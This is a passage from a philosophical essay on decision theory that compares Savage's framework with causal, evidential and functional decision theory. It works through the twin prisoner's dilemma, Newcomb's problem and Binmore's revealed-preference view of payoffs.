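Row cannot perform the third act, since she would have to match a move that she can't see. Savage's theorem still requires her to have preferences about such acts. Only two of the sixteen functions from two states to four outcomes are available to her. Elliott notes that some functions of this kind don't make sense. One of the sixteen gives Row the temptation payoff in the state where Column defects, although she can get that payoff only from a cooperator. This problem affects Savage's theory whichever states Row uses, so it favors neither cooperation nor defection.

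The derivation is valid, but a parallel one implies that the student shouldn't study. Her states are "will pass" and "won't pass", the outcome in each is better if she doesn't study, and the same three postulates apply. Nobody would conclude that rational preferences rule out studying. The natural explanation is that she chose the wrong states, and someone who thinks that twins should cooperate can say that Column's moves are the wrong states too.

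### Four response patterns

The student can correct her mistake without giving up any of Savage's postulates by redefining the states to describe how her result depends on what she does. She might pass either way (probability 0.2), pass only if she studies (0.7), fail either way (0.1), or pass only if she doesn't study (0). The same probabilities now apply to both acts, and the expected utilities are again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Not studying no longer dominates, because in the state where she passes only if she studies, it gives her −2 and studying gives her 1.

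Row can redraw her own table in the same way. Her states become four patterns that Column's behavior might follow. The probabilities below are one possible assignment.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Matches Row | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Cooperating is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. These figures are the same as Ada's because Column has a 90% chance of cooperating if Row cooperates (the first and third patterns) and a 10% chance if she defects (the first and fourth). Row uses a single probability distribution for both acts, as Savage's formula requires, and she cooperates. Defecting doesn't dominate, because cooperating is better against a player who matches her.

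Write *a*, *d*, *m* and *o* for the probabilities of the four patterns, in the order of the table. With the standard payoffs, Row should cooperate when

2*m* > 2*a* + *d* + 5*o*.

If Row gives no weight to the last two patterns, the left side is 0 and she always defects. The table then reduces to its first two columns, the two states used earlier to derive defection. Her preferences satisfy the same postulates whether or not she gives those patterns weight, and her choice depends on whether she thinks Column might match her.

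These four states also result from a general method for constructing states. Karni's *States of nature and the nature of states* (2017) starts with a list of actions and a list of outcomes, and defines each state as a rule that assigns an outcome to every action. Row's two moves and four outcomes give sixteen such rules. But cooperating can only lead to R or S, and defecting can only lead to T or P, so only four of the rules are possible, and these are the four response patterns.

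Karni applies this method to Savage's omelet. The cook can inspect the egg by breaking it into the bowl or into a saucer, and in principle the two inspections could give different results for the same egg. Savage's two states rule this out from the start. In Karni's version, the cook decides whether to rule it out, by judging whether the inspections can go wrong. Similarly, a table with only Column's two moves rules out responsive players in advance, while the four-pattern table lets Row decide how likely they are.

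Row can never fully check which pattern was true. If both players cooperate, Column may be someone who always cooperates or someone who matches her, and finding out would require knowing what he would have done if she had defected. Karni makes this point about a patient who has surgery at one hospital and never learns how the same operation would have gone at another. Row's probabilities also aren't unique. If she gave 0.9 to "matches Row" and 0.1 to "does the opposite", her two expected utilities would still be 2.7 and 1.4.

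### Fitting the example to Savage's theorem

Savage's full theorem doesn't apply to a world with only four states. One of his postulates says that if an agent prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into groups so improbable that changing either act's outcome in any one group doesn't change her preference. The four patterns are too coarse for this, because if cooperating gave Row 0 instead of 3 against a player who matches her, its expected utility would fall from 2.7 to 0.3, and she would defect.

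Savage suggests imagining a coin that the agent tosses many times. Suppose the coin is fair and has nothing to do with Column. Two tosses can come out in four ways, so they divide the four patterns into sixteen groups, the largest of which each have a probability of 0.2. The most damaging change is now to raise defection's payoff from 1 to 5 in one of these largest groups. That adds 0.8 to defection's expected utility, which is less than cooperation's lead of 1.3.

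Closer comparisons between other acts would need more tosses, and no finite number is enough for all of them. A state therefore has to specify both Column's pattern and an endless sequence of heads and tails. If Row assigns a probability to every set of these states, she can rank all functions from the states to the four outcomes by expected utility, and her preferences then satisfy all of Savage's postulates. The coin doesn't affect the outcome of either of her actual moves, so cooperating is still worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

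### Nozick's two principles

In his 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem, Nozick made the choice of states a serious philosophical problem. Schmidtz and Wright show how this problem arises. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty.

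If the states are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is mistaken", neither act dominates. The expected payoff is then $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. So two principles that sound like common sense give opposite advice. The first is to choose an act that dominates the others, and the second is to maximize expected utility, using the probability of each state given the act. Richard Jeffrey had introduced this way of calculating expected utility four years earlier.

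Schmidtz and Wright redraw the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, with "partner plays like you" and "partner plays unlike you" as the states. A 90% chance of a match then favors cooperating, as it did for Ada. They consider this second table a mistake if the players can't influence each other, because it hides that one move is dominant. On their reading, Nozick's crucial question was whether an act influences a state, and a merely probabilistic link should not affect the choice.

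If states must instead be probabilistically independent of acts, Row's beliefs determine which states she can use. If, like Ada, she expects a match with probability 0.9 whichever move she makes, Column's moves don't qualify as states. If she expects him to cooperate with probability 0.7 whatever she does, the chance of a match is 0.7 if she cooperates and 0.3 if she defects, so "plays like me" doesn't qualify. Both sets of states qualify only if she expects him to cooperate with probability one half whatever she does.

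*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* treats this as the basic division between the two theories. EDT requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. Each side thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake.

### Which states Row may use

Savage calls a simplified decision problem a "small world" and admits, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He thinks selecting them may be a matter of judgment and experience.

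He does remark that using a larger world in place of a smaller one does no harm in principle, but that doesn't justify combining the two sets of states here. A state in which Column both matches Row's move and cooperates would imply that Row cooperates too. Defecting would be impossible in that state, so Row couldn't use it to compare her two moves.

When the players are isolated, a causal decision theorist has a good reason to exclude "matches Row". As a response pattern, it means that Column would cooperate if Row cooperated and would defect if she defected. But he can't detect her move, so he would make the same move whichever she chose. That leaves only the patterns "always cooperates" and "always defects", which amount to his two moves. The causal theorist can agree that twins nearly always match, and will say that Row's move is evidence about which of these two patterns is true of Column.

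"Matches Row" could also mean that the two moves will be the same. Twins have good reason to believe this, but it isn't causally independent of what Row does. If Column is going to cooperate, Row makes it true by cooperating and false by defecting, just as the student affects whether she passes. So neither reading makes "matches Row" both likely and outside Row's influence.

The causal theorist can also explain why the twin case differs from the student's. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent in Newcomb's problem whose friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do as well as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever the opaque one contained, so the agent can follow the advice without hearing it. A friend who had seen Column's move would likewise always tell Row to defect. But a friend who knew how the student's result depended on her work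 would usually tell her to study.

These arguments are convincing if states have to be causally independent of acts, but Savage's postulates don't mention causes. The forum essay *coherent care* places his framework closer to CDT than to EDT, on the grounds that CDT needs counterfactual structure in addition to probabilities and utilities. Savage's functions can supply that structure, because they specify what each act would lead to in each state. But they can describe a Column who responds to Row as easily as one who doesn't, so someone still has to decide which is possible.

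If Column learned Row's move before choosing his own, a causal theorist would accept the four-pattern table and, with the probabilities shown there, would cooperate. She might also give "matches Row" some weight if she weren't sure that the players were isolated. Schmidtz and Wright take this view of Newcomb's problem and would take only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out that their choice influenced the prediction. If utility is proportional to money, a probability of influence above one in a thousand is enough to justify that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, if Row divides the rest of her confidence equally between "always cooperates" and "always defects", the probability that Column responds to her move must exceed 3/7, or about 43%, before she would cooperate, so slight doubt about the players' isolation wouldn't be enough.

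## Causal and evidential expected utility, each with its own theorem

Ada and a causal decision theorist can agree that the twins' moves will probably match and that neither twin can influence the other. They disagree about which belief should determine the probabilities in Row's calculation, and each side has a formula for expected utility based on its answer.

### The two formulas

The evidential formula weights each payoff by the probability of the state given the act:

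*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* | *A*)*u*(*A*, *S*).

Here *A* is an act, the sum runs over the states *S*, and *P*(*S* | *A*) is the probability of *S* and *A* together divided by the probability of *A*. If Row expects a match with probability 0.9 whichever move she makes, *V* is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Ada chose to cooperate based on these same figures.

The causal formula uses the probability of a conditional sentence instead:

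*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* □→ *S*)*u*(*A*, *S*),

where *A* □→ *S* means "if *A* were performed, *S* would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper later developed and published it. They used *V* for an act's worth as news and *U* for its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals.

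Row can't influence Column, so "if I cooperated, Column would cooperate" and "if I defected, Column would cooperate" are each true exactly when Column is going to cooperate. Both sentences therefore have the same probability, *q*, and the causal formula gives 3*q* for cooperating and 1 + 4*q* for defecting.

For a twin, *q*, her probability that Column will cooperate, depends on what she expects to do herself. It is 0.9 if she is sure she will cooperate, 0.1 if she is sure she will defect, and 0.5 if she thinks she is equally likely to do either.

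| | Sure she will cooperate (*q* = 0.9) | Undecided (*q* = 0.5) | Sure she will defect (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* of cooperating | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| *U* of defecting | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 |

A causal decision theorist compares the two figures within each column, and defecting has the higher figure in every column. An evidential decision theorist compares the 2.7 at the top left with the 1.4 at the bottom right. The two theories agree about what a twin should expect from the act she is sure to perform, but disagree about the alternative. If she is sure she will cooperate, she expects 2.7 under either theory, but the causal theorist holds that she would have expected 4.6 had she defected.

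In some other problems, the causal ranking itself depends on what the agent expects to do. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that the city was chosen using a reliable prediction of where he will be. Whichever city he decides on, he then has reason to think the other would be safer. Row's ranking stays the same whatever Row expects to do, because defecting has the higher causal expected utility at every value of *q*.

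The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to both theories on the grounds that an agent who is still deliberating has no probabilities for her own acts. The evidential formula requires these probabilities, because it divides by the probability of the act. Joyce replied that the causal formula can be used without them, and that a deliberating agent may have them anyway. Bets would be a poor way to measure them, since a bet on her own act can change how likely she is to perform it.

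### Dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper's conditionals are a problem when chance is involved, because their probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose Column will toss a coin to choose his move. Then it may be false that he would cooperate if Row cooperated, and also false that he would defect if Row cooperated, because either could happen.

In 1981, Lewis avoided this problem by building causation into the states. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. If *K* ranges over these hypotheses, the formula is

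*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*)*u*(*A*, *K*).

One such hypothesis is that Column has a 50% chance of cooperating whatever Row does, which makes cooperating worth 1.5 and defecting worth 3. The four response patterns in the earlier table are also dependency hypotheses. As before, Row defects if she is certain that the players are isolated.

Lewis's formula uses the same probabilities for every act, so it is reliable only with suitable states. If Row used "the moves match" and "the moves differ" as her states, with a 90% chance of a match, she would get Ada's figures. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the causal answer even with these states. "If I cooperated, the moves would match" has probability *q*, and "if I defected, the moves would match" has probability 1 − *q*, so cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth (1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 1 + 4*q*, as before.

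### Functional decision theory

Supporters of functional decision theory treat a move as the output of a decision procedure, and ask what would happen if the procedure had a certain output. Their rule has the same shape as the others:

*F*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* | do(the procedure outputs *A*))*u*(*A*, *S*).

The "do" marks an intervention. Row supposes that something sets the output to *A*, lets everything that depends on the output change with it, and holds the rest fixed. If Column runs the same procedure, his move changes too.

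Suppose Row thinks that Column runs her procedure with probability *s*, and that otherwise he is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating has an expected utility of 3*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*) and defecting has one of *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better if *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%. This is the same threshold that a causal decision theorist reached earlier for the probability that Column responds to Row's move. In effect, functional decision theorists treat a player who shares Row's procedure as causal decision theorists treat a player who can see her move and copy it.

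Functional and evidential decision theory differ when the moves correlate for some reason other than a shared procedure. Suppose a gene inclines its carriers to cooperate on impulse, and Row knows that she and Column both have it or both lack it. Her cooperation would be evidence that he will cooperate, but he doesn't run her procedure, so *F* favors defecting.

The functional rule faces a difficulty because a procedure is a kind of calculation. If Row's procedure outputs "defect" for this problem, it is mathematically impossible for it to output "cooperate", just as it is for 7 + 5 to be 13. A supporter of the rule has to explain which other facts would change if we supposed that it did, and there is no generally accepted explanation.

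### Ranking propositions

This dispute cannot arise within Savage's theorem, because the theorem assigns each state the same probability whichever act is chosen. Later theorems apply to agents who rank things other than Savage's acts.

In Jeffrey's evidential theory, agents rank propositions, such as "Row cooperates", "Column cooperates" and "both cooperate". An agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics for the representation theorem. The theorem's central axiom is that if *A* and *B* can't both be true and the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" ranks between them.

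For Row, "I cooperate" amounts to "we both cooperate, or only I do", so its value lies between 3 and 0. The value of "I defect" lies between 5 and 1. The axiom therefore allows cooperating to be worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. A further axiom makes a disjunction's position between its parts depend consistently on how probable the parts are. If the agent also ranks a rich enough set of propositions, her ranking matches the formula for *V* under some probability function and some utility function. The probabilities may not be unique, because different pairs of functions can represent the same preferences unless the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

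A causal decision theorist can accept this theorem as an account of how much Row would welcome various pieces of news. But she rejects the claim that Row should perform the act that would be the best news, a rule that is not part of the theorem.

### Ranking acts under hypotheses

Ellery Eells, who defended evidential decision theory, complained that a causal theory by Brian Skyrms had no representation theorem. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) supplied one by adapting Peter Fishburn's 1973 result. Skyrms's theory is formally equivalent to Lewis's.

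Armendt's agents rank propositions and lotteries over propositions. They also have conditional preferences, which are preferences for one thing on the hypothesis that another is true. A conditional preference differs from a preference for the two together. For example, Armendt would like to have medical insurance, on the hypothesis that he is in the hospital with a serious illness, much more than he would like to be in the hospital, on the hypothesis that he has insurance.

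The hypothesis can also concern the act that the agent is evaluating. In the table above, for example, defecting is worth 1.4 to Row on the hypothesis that she defects and 4.6 on the hypothesis that she cooperates, because each hypothesis is evidence about what Column will do.

From eleven axioms, the theorem derives a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. For any list of hypotheses *B* of which exactly one is true,

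*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*B*)*U*(*A*, *B*),

where *U*(*A*, *B*) is the utility of *A* on the hypothesis *B*. The weights are the plain probabilities of the hypotheses, not their probabilities given the act. If Row is evenly undecided, defecting is worth 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3, as in the middle column of the table.

Savage could not say how to select the states in a decision problem. Armendt gives a sufficient condition in terms of preference alone. A hypothesis can serve as a state if, once the agent has assumed it, also assuming that she performs the act doesn't change how she values the act. "Column defects" meets this condition, because defecting is worth 1 either way. "The moves match" fails it. If Row is evenly undecided, defecting is worth 3 on that hypothesis, the average of the 5 she would get if both players were about to cooperate and the 1 she would get if both were about to defect.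 If she also assumes that she defects, it is worth only 1.

This test relies on causal beliefs that Row's preferences already reflect. On the hypothesis that both players cooperate, she values defecting at 5 because she thinks Column would still have cooperated if she had defected. Another player might value defecting at 1.4 whether she assumed that she would defect or that she would cooperate. Armendt shows that if assuming an act makes no difference to its value, and the agent has described its consequences fully, then the causal and evidential formulas agree. He finds it highly plausible that the assumption should make a difference in Newcomb's problem, but that is a judgment about a case, and the eleven axioms don't require it.

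### One theorem for both theories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce's 1999 theorem yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of a state on the supposition of an act. The evidential interpretation is ordinary conditional probability. For the causal interpretation, Joyce uses imaging, an operation Lewis introduced. Imaging moves the probability of each world where the agent doesn't perform the act to nearby worlds where she does.

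Suppose Row is evenly undecided and expects a match with probability 0.9. She can suppose that she cooperates in either way:

| | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supposing anything | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional on cooperating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaged on cooperating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Row finds the conditional probabilities by discarding the worlds where she defects and scaling up the rest. She finds the imaged probabilities by moving the probability of each world where she defects to the world where she cooperates and Column's move is the same. So 0.05 moves from "only Row defects" to "both cooperate", and 0.45 moves from "both defect" to "only Row cooperates". Cooperating has an expected utility of 2.7 with the conditional probabilities and 1.5 with the imaged ones.

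Imaging leads to defection only because Row counts a world as nearby if Column's move is the same there. If she thought the nearest world to "both defect" was "both cooperate", and the nearest to "only Row defects" was "only Row cooperates", imaging would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as conditioning does.

### Ranking interventions

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) describes agents who rank interventions. An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values and can be conditional, as in "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000".

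An agent's indifference between interventions shows what she thinks causes what. Suppose both players are on course to defect. If Row thinks she can't influence Column, she will be indifferent between an intervention that makes her cooperate and one that also makes Column defect, because Column would defect anyway. If she thinks Column would copy her, she will be indifferent between an intervention that makes her cooperate and one that makes both players cooperate.

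Halpern and Piermont use five axioms. One is a consistency condition on preferences between conditional interventions, and another ensures that the agent has only one causal model in mind. The other three require that every intervention has a definite result for each variable, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else, and that influence never runs in a circle. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximizing expected utility with some causal model, probability distribution over background circumstances and utility function. A second theorem gives the condition under which the model is unique in the circumstances she takes seriously. It isn't unique if she is indifferent between two results, because we then can't tell from her preferences which one she expects.

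Both of the Rows just described can satisfy these axioms. The theorem recovers whatever causal beliefs an agent has, and a modeler can use it to check whether any causal model fits the agent's preferences.

The axioms also leave open which variable Row sets when she chooses. Consider a model in which one shared procedure determines both players' moves and is equally likely to output either. If she sets only her own move, Column's is unaffected, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. If she sets the procedure's output, both moves change, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. Causal decision theorists have the first calculation in mind, and functional decision theorists the second. An evidential decision theorist might deny that choosing is like intervening.

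Armendt wrote that his theorem would put causal decision theory "on an equal footing" with rivals that already had theorems. It does, but it can't show that the causal theory is better. Each rule has its own axioms, so an agent who cooperates with her twin and an agent who defects can both cite a theorem that represents them as maximizing an expected utility. Anyone who uses the axioms to argue for defection must first argue, on grounds outside the theorems, that Row should rank acts by *U*.

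Any such theorem is also limited in what it can justify, because the axioms require a person's preferences to cohere with each other, not with his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose evidence leads him to give heads a probability of 40%, but who is confused about bets and chooses among them as if the probability were 60%. His preferences can still satisfy every axiom.

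### The case for the causal formula

Lewis calls defecting "ratting" because he considers it rational. To argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, he removes its inessential details. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars and may also get a million, and only the condition for getting the million differs from Newcomb's problem. A prisoner gets the million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his own thousand, while in Newcomb's problem the agent gets it if and only if someone predicts that she will not take hers.

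Lewis then argues that the prediction needn't come before her choice, so long as she can't affect it, and that nobody needs to make a prediction at all. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could be used to predict her choice. One such process is watching what a replica of her does when given the same choice, and the most readily available replica is another person in her position, namely the other prisoner.

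If Lewis is right, anyone who would take both boxes should also defect against a twin, because each choice gets her more than she would otherwise have had. The standard payoffs fit this pattern, except that the gain varies. Defecting gains Row 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas in Lewis's game it always gains a thousand dollars.

The two formulas conflict even if the match probability is 0.9, when Row thinks all four outcomes are possible. So the objection that the two problems require different beliefs has little force in that case. The objection relies on a player who is certain of a match. She rules out the two lopsided outcomes, so she faces a choice between two outcomes and not a prisoner's dilemma.

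The more serious limitation is that someone convinced she should take only the opaque box can use Lewis's argument to conclude that she should cooperate with her twin. Lewis acknowledges this when he describes the two opinions in favor of declining the thousand as one opinion "in two guises". To conclude that she should defect, he needs an independent reason for taking both boxes.

Causal decision theorists find one in cases where following *V* seems to mean giving up something good just to get good news. Armendt discusses an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Armendt sets the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000. With his probabilities, *V* is about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so the evidential formula favors refraining. But smoking is better by about 2 points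 whether or not the agent has the gene. By refraining, she would give up a pleasure for evidence that she is healthy, without becoming any healthier. Similarly, a twin who cooperates gives up 1 or 2 points for evidence that Column is cooperating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two other recent arguments for preferring the causal theory. Bacon (2022) argues that only agents who follow it maximize the expectation of actual value, and Nielsen (2024) argues that it is the only theory that respects the value of information.

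Leslie (1991) thinks that cooperating with a perfect double is more than a sign that the double cooperates too. He imagines a universe whose halves duplicate each other, so that if he threw a stone, his double in the other half would throw one too. To get a bird killed there, he would only need to throw a stone appropriately here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He grants that it isn't true causation but considers it just as good for making sure things get done.

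This disagreement affects the causal formula itself. If "if I cooperated, my twin would cooperate" and "if I defected, my twin would defect" are both certain, then *U* is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Causal decision theorists avoid this result by requiring Row to hold the past fixed when she supposes a different move, so she can't reason backward from her move to the shared makeup that led to it, and then forward to her twin's move. That restriction is reasonable if the formula is meant to track what she can bring about, but someone who doubts that this is its purpose can reject the restriction and keep the formula.

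### The case for the evidential formula

The best-known argument for evidential expected utility is that people who follow it end up better off. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 players in 500 pairs, half the players cooperate, half defect, and the two players' moves match in 90% of the pairs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 450 players get 3 | 50 players get 0 | 2.7 |
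| **Defectors** | 50 players get 5 | 450 players get 1 | 1.4 |

Cooperators get almost twice as much on average, and everyone could have predicted this. If defection is rational, one might ask why the rational players get less.

Causal decision theorists reply that the cooperators had better luck with their partners. Defectors got more than cooperators with either kind of partner, 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperated and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defected. The cooperators are ahead overall only because 90% of them had a cooperative partner, compared with 10% of the defectors, and no player caused her partner to cooperate. Causal decision theorists likewise say that Newcomb's problem rewards people for being irrational.

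This reply shows that the averages don't prove that cooperating is rational, but it relies on a comparison that evidential decision theorists reject. They don't think Row should compare herself with defectors who had the same kind of partner, because if she defected she would probably have a different kind of partner. Both sides accept the numbers in the table but still disagree, as they did at the start, about whether Row should compare within its columns or across its rows.

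Some writers think that if the twins are certain to match, Row faces a choice between 3 and 1. Howard Sobel argued that certainty makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better to take both. By the same reasoning, a twin who cooperates and gets 3 would have got 5 by defecting, even though it was certain that she wouldn't defect. Many people who find defection plausible when a match is 90% likely find it much less plausible when a match is certain, because then no twin ever receives the 5 points.

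### Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation

Eells thought that evidential decision theorists could reach the same answer as causal decision theorists without referring to causes. Row can learn by introspection what makes twins act alike, such as their shared beliefs and desires. Once she knows this, her move gives her no further evidence about Column. Philosophers call this the tickle defense because the agent notices an inner "tickle", the common cause that would otherwise have been hidden.

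Suppose the twins share an inclination, which is equally likely to favor cooperating or defecting, and each independently follows it 90% of the time. If Row doesn't know which inclination they have, the chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The evidential formula then gives 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting. If she notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she expects Column to cooperate with probability 0.9 whichever move she makes, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. If she notices the opposite inclination, the figures are 0.3 and 1.4. Either way, both formulas now give defecting the higher value.

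The smoker can reason similarly. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, and she already feels the urge, refraining gives her no further evidence that she lacks the gene.

This defense depends on how much agents know about themselves. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose according to them, and a theory of rational choice should prescribe the right choice for them too. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent can know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they will produce her choice. Eells later proposed a version in which the agent keeps updating as she deliberates. Simon Huttegger, who has developed this approach for Newcomb's problem, notes that the two theories may still prescribe different choices if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

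The tickle defense works best for partners who share tastes or habits. It works worst for those who share an entire way of reaching decisions, as atom-for-atom duplicates do. Whatever Row has noticed about herself, she still has to take the last step from her reasons to her move, and her duplicate takes that step in the same way. Her move therefore remains evidence about his until she has made it.

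Even where it succeeds, it shows only that a suitably self-aware player has equal probabilities for Column's moves, which is the premise Ada lacked. That premise comes from the player's self-knowledge, so Jeffrey's axioms alone still don't imply defection. A less self-aware player who cooperates doesn't violate any of them.

### Comparing the theories as policies

People arguing about who ends up richer often don't specify the standard of comparison. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes that the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education.

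Sjölander adds a third candidate, personal decision theory, under which each agent does what would be best for her rather than what would be best on average for the population. Suppose smoking would give 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and not smoking would give those 60% a utility of 0 and the rest 1. If everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone would smoke, and average utility would be 0.6. It would be 1 if everyone instead followed personal decision theory and knew what suited them.

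The results assume that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to estimate. For personal decision theory, this is a strong assumption, because it means that each agent knows exactly how every act would turn out for her. The results also assume that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act she performs.

Under the first assumption, Sjölander proves that any two agents who both follow evidential decision theory, or both follow causal decision theory, choose the same act. Adding the second assumption, he proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory and any other theory that has everyone perform the same act, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory.

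The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory the agent follows. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when the policy-maker switches people from evidential to causal decision theory. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to take one box, and finds that causal decision theory does better if Δ is less than the small sum divided by the large one. With a thousand and a million dollars, this threshold is 0.001. If Δ is larger, evidential decision theory does better.

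Sjölander considers only agents who act independently of each other and doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but a similar calculation works with the standard payoffs. Suppose the policy-maker chooses which decision theory Row follows. If Row follows evidential decision theory and cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 0.9, and Row gets 2.7 on average. If she follows causal decision theory and defects, Column cooperates with probability 0.9 − Δ, and she gets 4.6 − 4Δ on average. She therefore does better with causal decision theory if Δ is below 0.475. If the policy applies to both players and they know they are twins, they each get 3 under evidential decision theory and 1 under causal decision theory.

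A causal decision theorist can accept that last comparison. The policy-maker's choice of theory affects what both twins do, so a policy-maker who followed causal decision theory would teach both twins to follow evidential decision theory. Each twin would still get 5 instead of 3 if she alone defected.

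## Whether the payoffs already settle the choice

Causal and evidential decision theorists take Row's payoffs as given and argue about her probabilities. Some economists think this argument is unnecessary, because a player with those payoffs defects by definition. In *Why all the fuss*, Ken Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and wonders why some scholars "feel such a deep need to deny the obvious". When his mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did, he would silently answer that he wasn't everybody and that his behavior wasn't going to change anyone else's.

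### Binmore's argument

Binmore works within revealed preference theory, which starts from choices and treats preferences and utilities as descriptions of them. If an agent takes B when she could have had A, the theorist assigns B the larger number. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes several passages in which Binmore applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. With Row and Column as the players, the argument runs as follows:

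1. Ask what Row would do if she knew that Column had cooperated. If she would defect, write down a larger payoff for T than for R.
2. Ask what she would do if she knew that Column had defected. If she would defect again, write down a larger payoff for P than for S.
3. Row would defect whichever move she learned of, so her choice doesn't depend on what she knows about Column. If she is consistent, she will defect whatever she guesses his move to be.

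On this view, the theorist wrote down a larger number for T because Row would defect against a cooperator, so it is a mistake to say that Row defects because 5 is more than 3. Binmore also concludes that a player who cooperates can't have been in a prisoner's dilemma, so whoever wrote down her payoffs got them wrong.

Steps 1 and 2 define the payoffs, but step 3 is an inference. It has the same form as the reasoning of Savage's businessman, and that reasoning is safe only if the agent's act makes no difference to how likely the states are. Steps 1 and 2 don't establish this.

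Ada, who expects her opponent's move to match hers with probability 0.9, gives the answers that steps 1 and 2 require. She would take 5 over 3 if she learned that he had cooperated, and 1 over 0 if she learned that he had defected. Binmore's procedure therefore assigns her the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But when she doesn't know his move, she cooperates. In both questions, she knows what he has done, so we can't tell from her answers how she estimates his move from her own.

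The student deciding whether to study wouldn't study if she already knew her result, so she would also give the answers that lead to step 3. If step 3 followed from what payoffs mean, a consistent student with her payoffs would, by definition, not study.

### Payoffs as rankings of outcomes

Binmore's conclusion would be a tautology if Row's payoffs recorded what she does in the game itself. Lehtinen argues that they can't, because Row picks one of two acts and nobody ever sees her choose among the four outcomes.

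A player's move can even mislead an observer about how she ranks the outcomes. In one of Lehtinen's examples, player 1 goes left or right, and then player 2 picks an outcome. After left, player 2 can pick A or D, and after right, B or C. Player 1 gets 3 from B, 2 from A and 0 from C or D, while player 2 gets 4 from A, 3 from C or D, and 2 from B. Player 1 foresees that left would lead to A and right to C, so she goes left. An observer who concluded that she prefers A to B would be wrong.

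Lehtinen takes another example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not, and if he proposes, she can accept or refuse. He prefers being accepted to being refused, but he can never choose between the two, because the decision is hers. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, makes the same point about the dilemma. Whichever move Row makes, she would rather have Column cooperate, but none of her moves can express this preference.

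Hausman thinks that payoffs represent a player's overall ranking of the outcomes, a state of mind that explains her choices only together with her beliefs. A belief can lead someone to choose the option she likes less. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on how economists model choice, describes an agent who prefers *x* to *y* but takes *y* because she wrongly thinks the alternative to *y* is *z*. Ada can likewise cooperate while preferring T to R, because her choice also depends on what she believes about her opponent.

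In 1973, the economist Amartya Sen raised a different worry about inferring preferences from choices. He argued that two prisoners might both stay silent because of a moral code, even though each ranks the outcomes as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Their choices would then be a poor guide to their preferences. Sen later called acting on principle in this way "commitment" and distinguished it from "sympathy," in which another person's welfare affects one's own.

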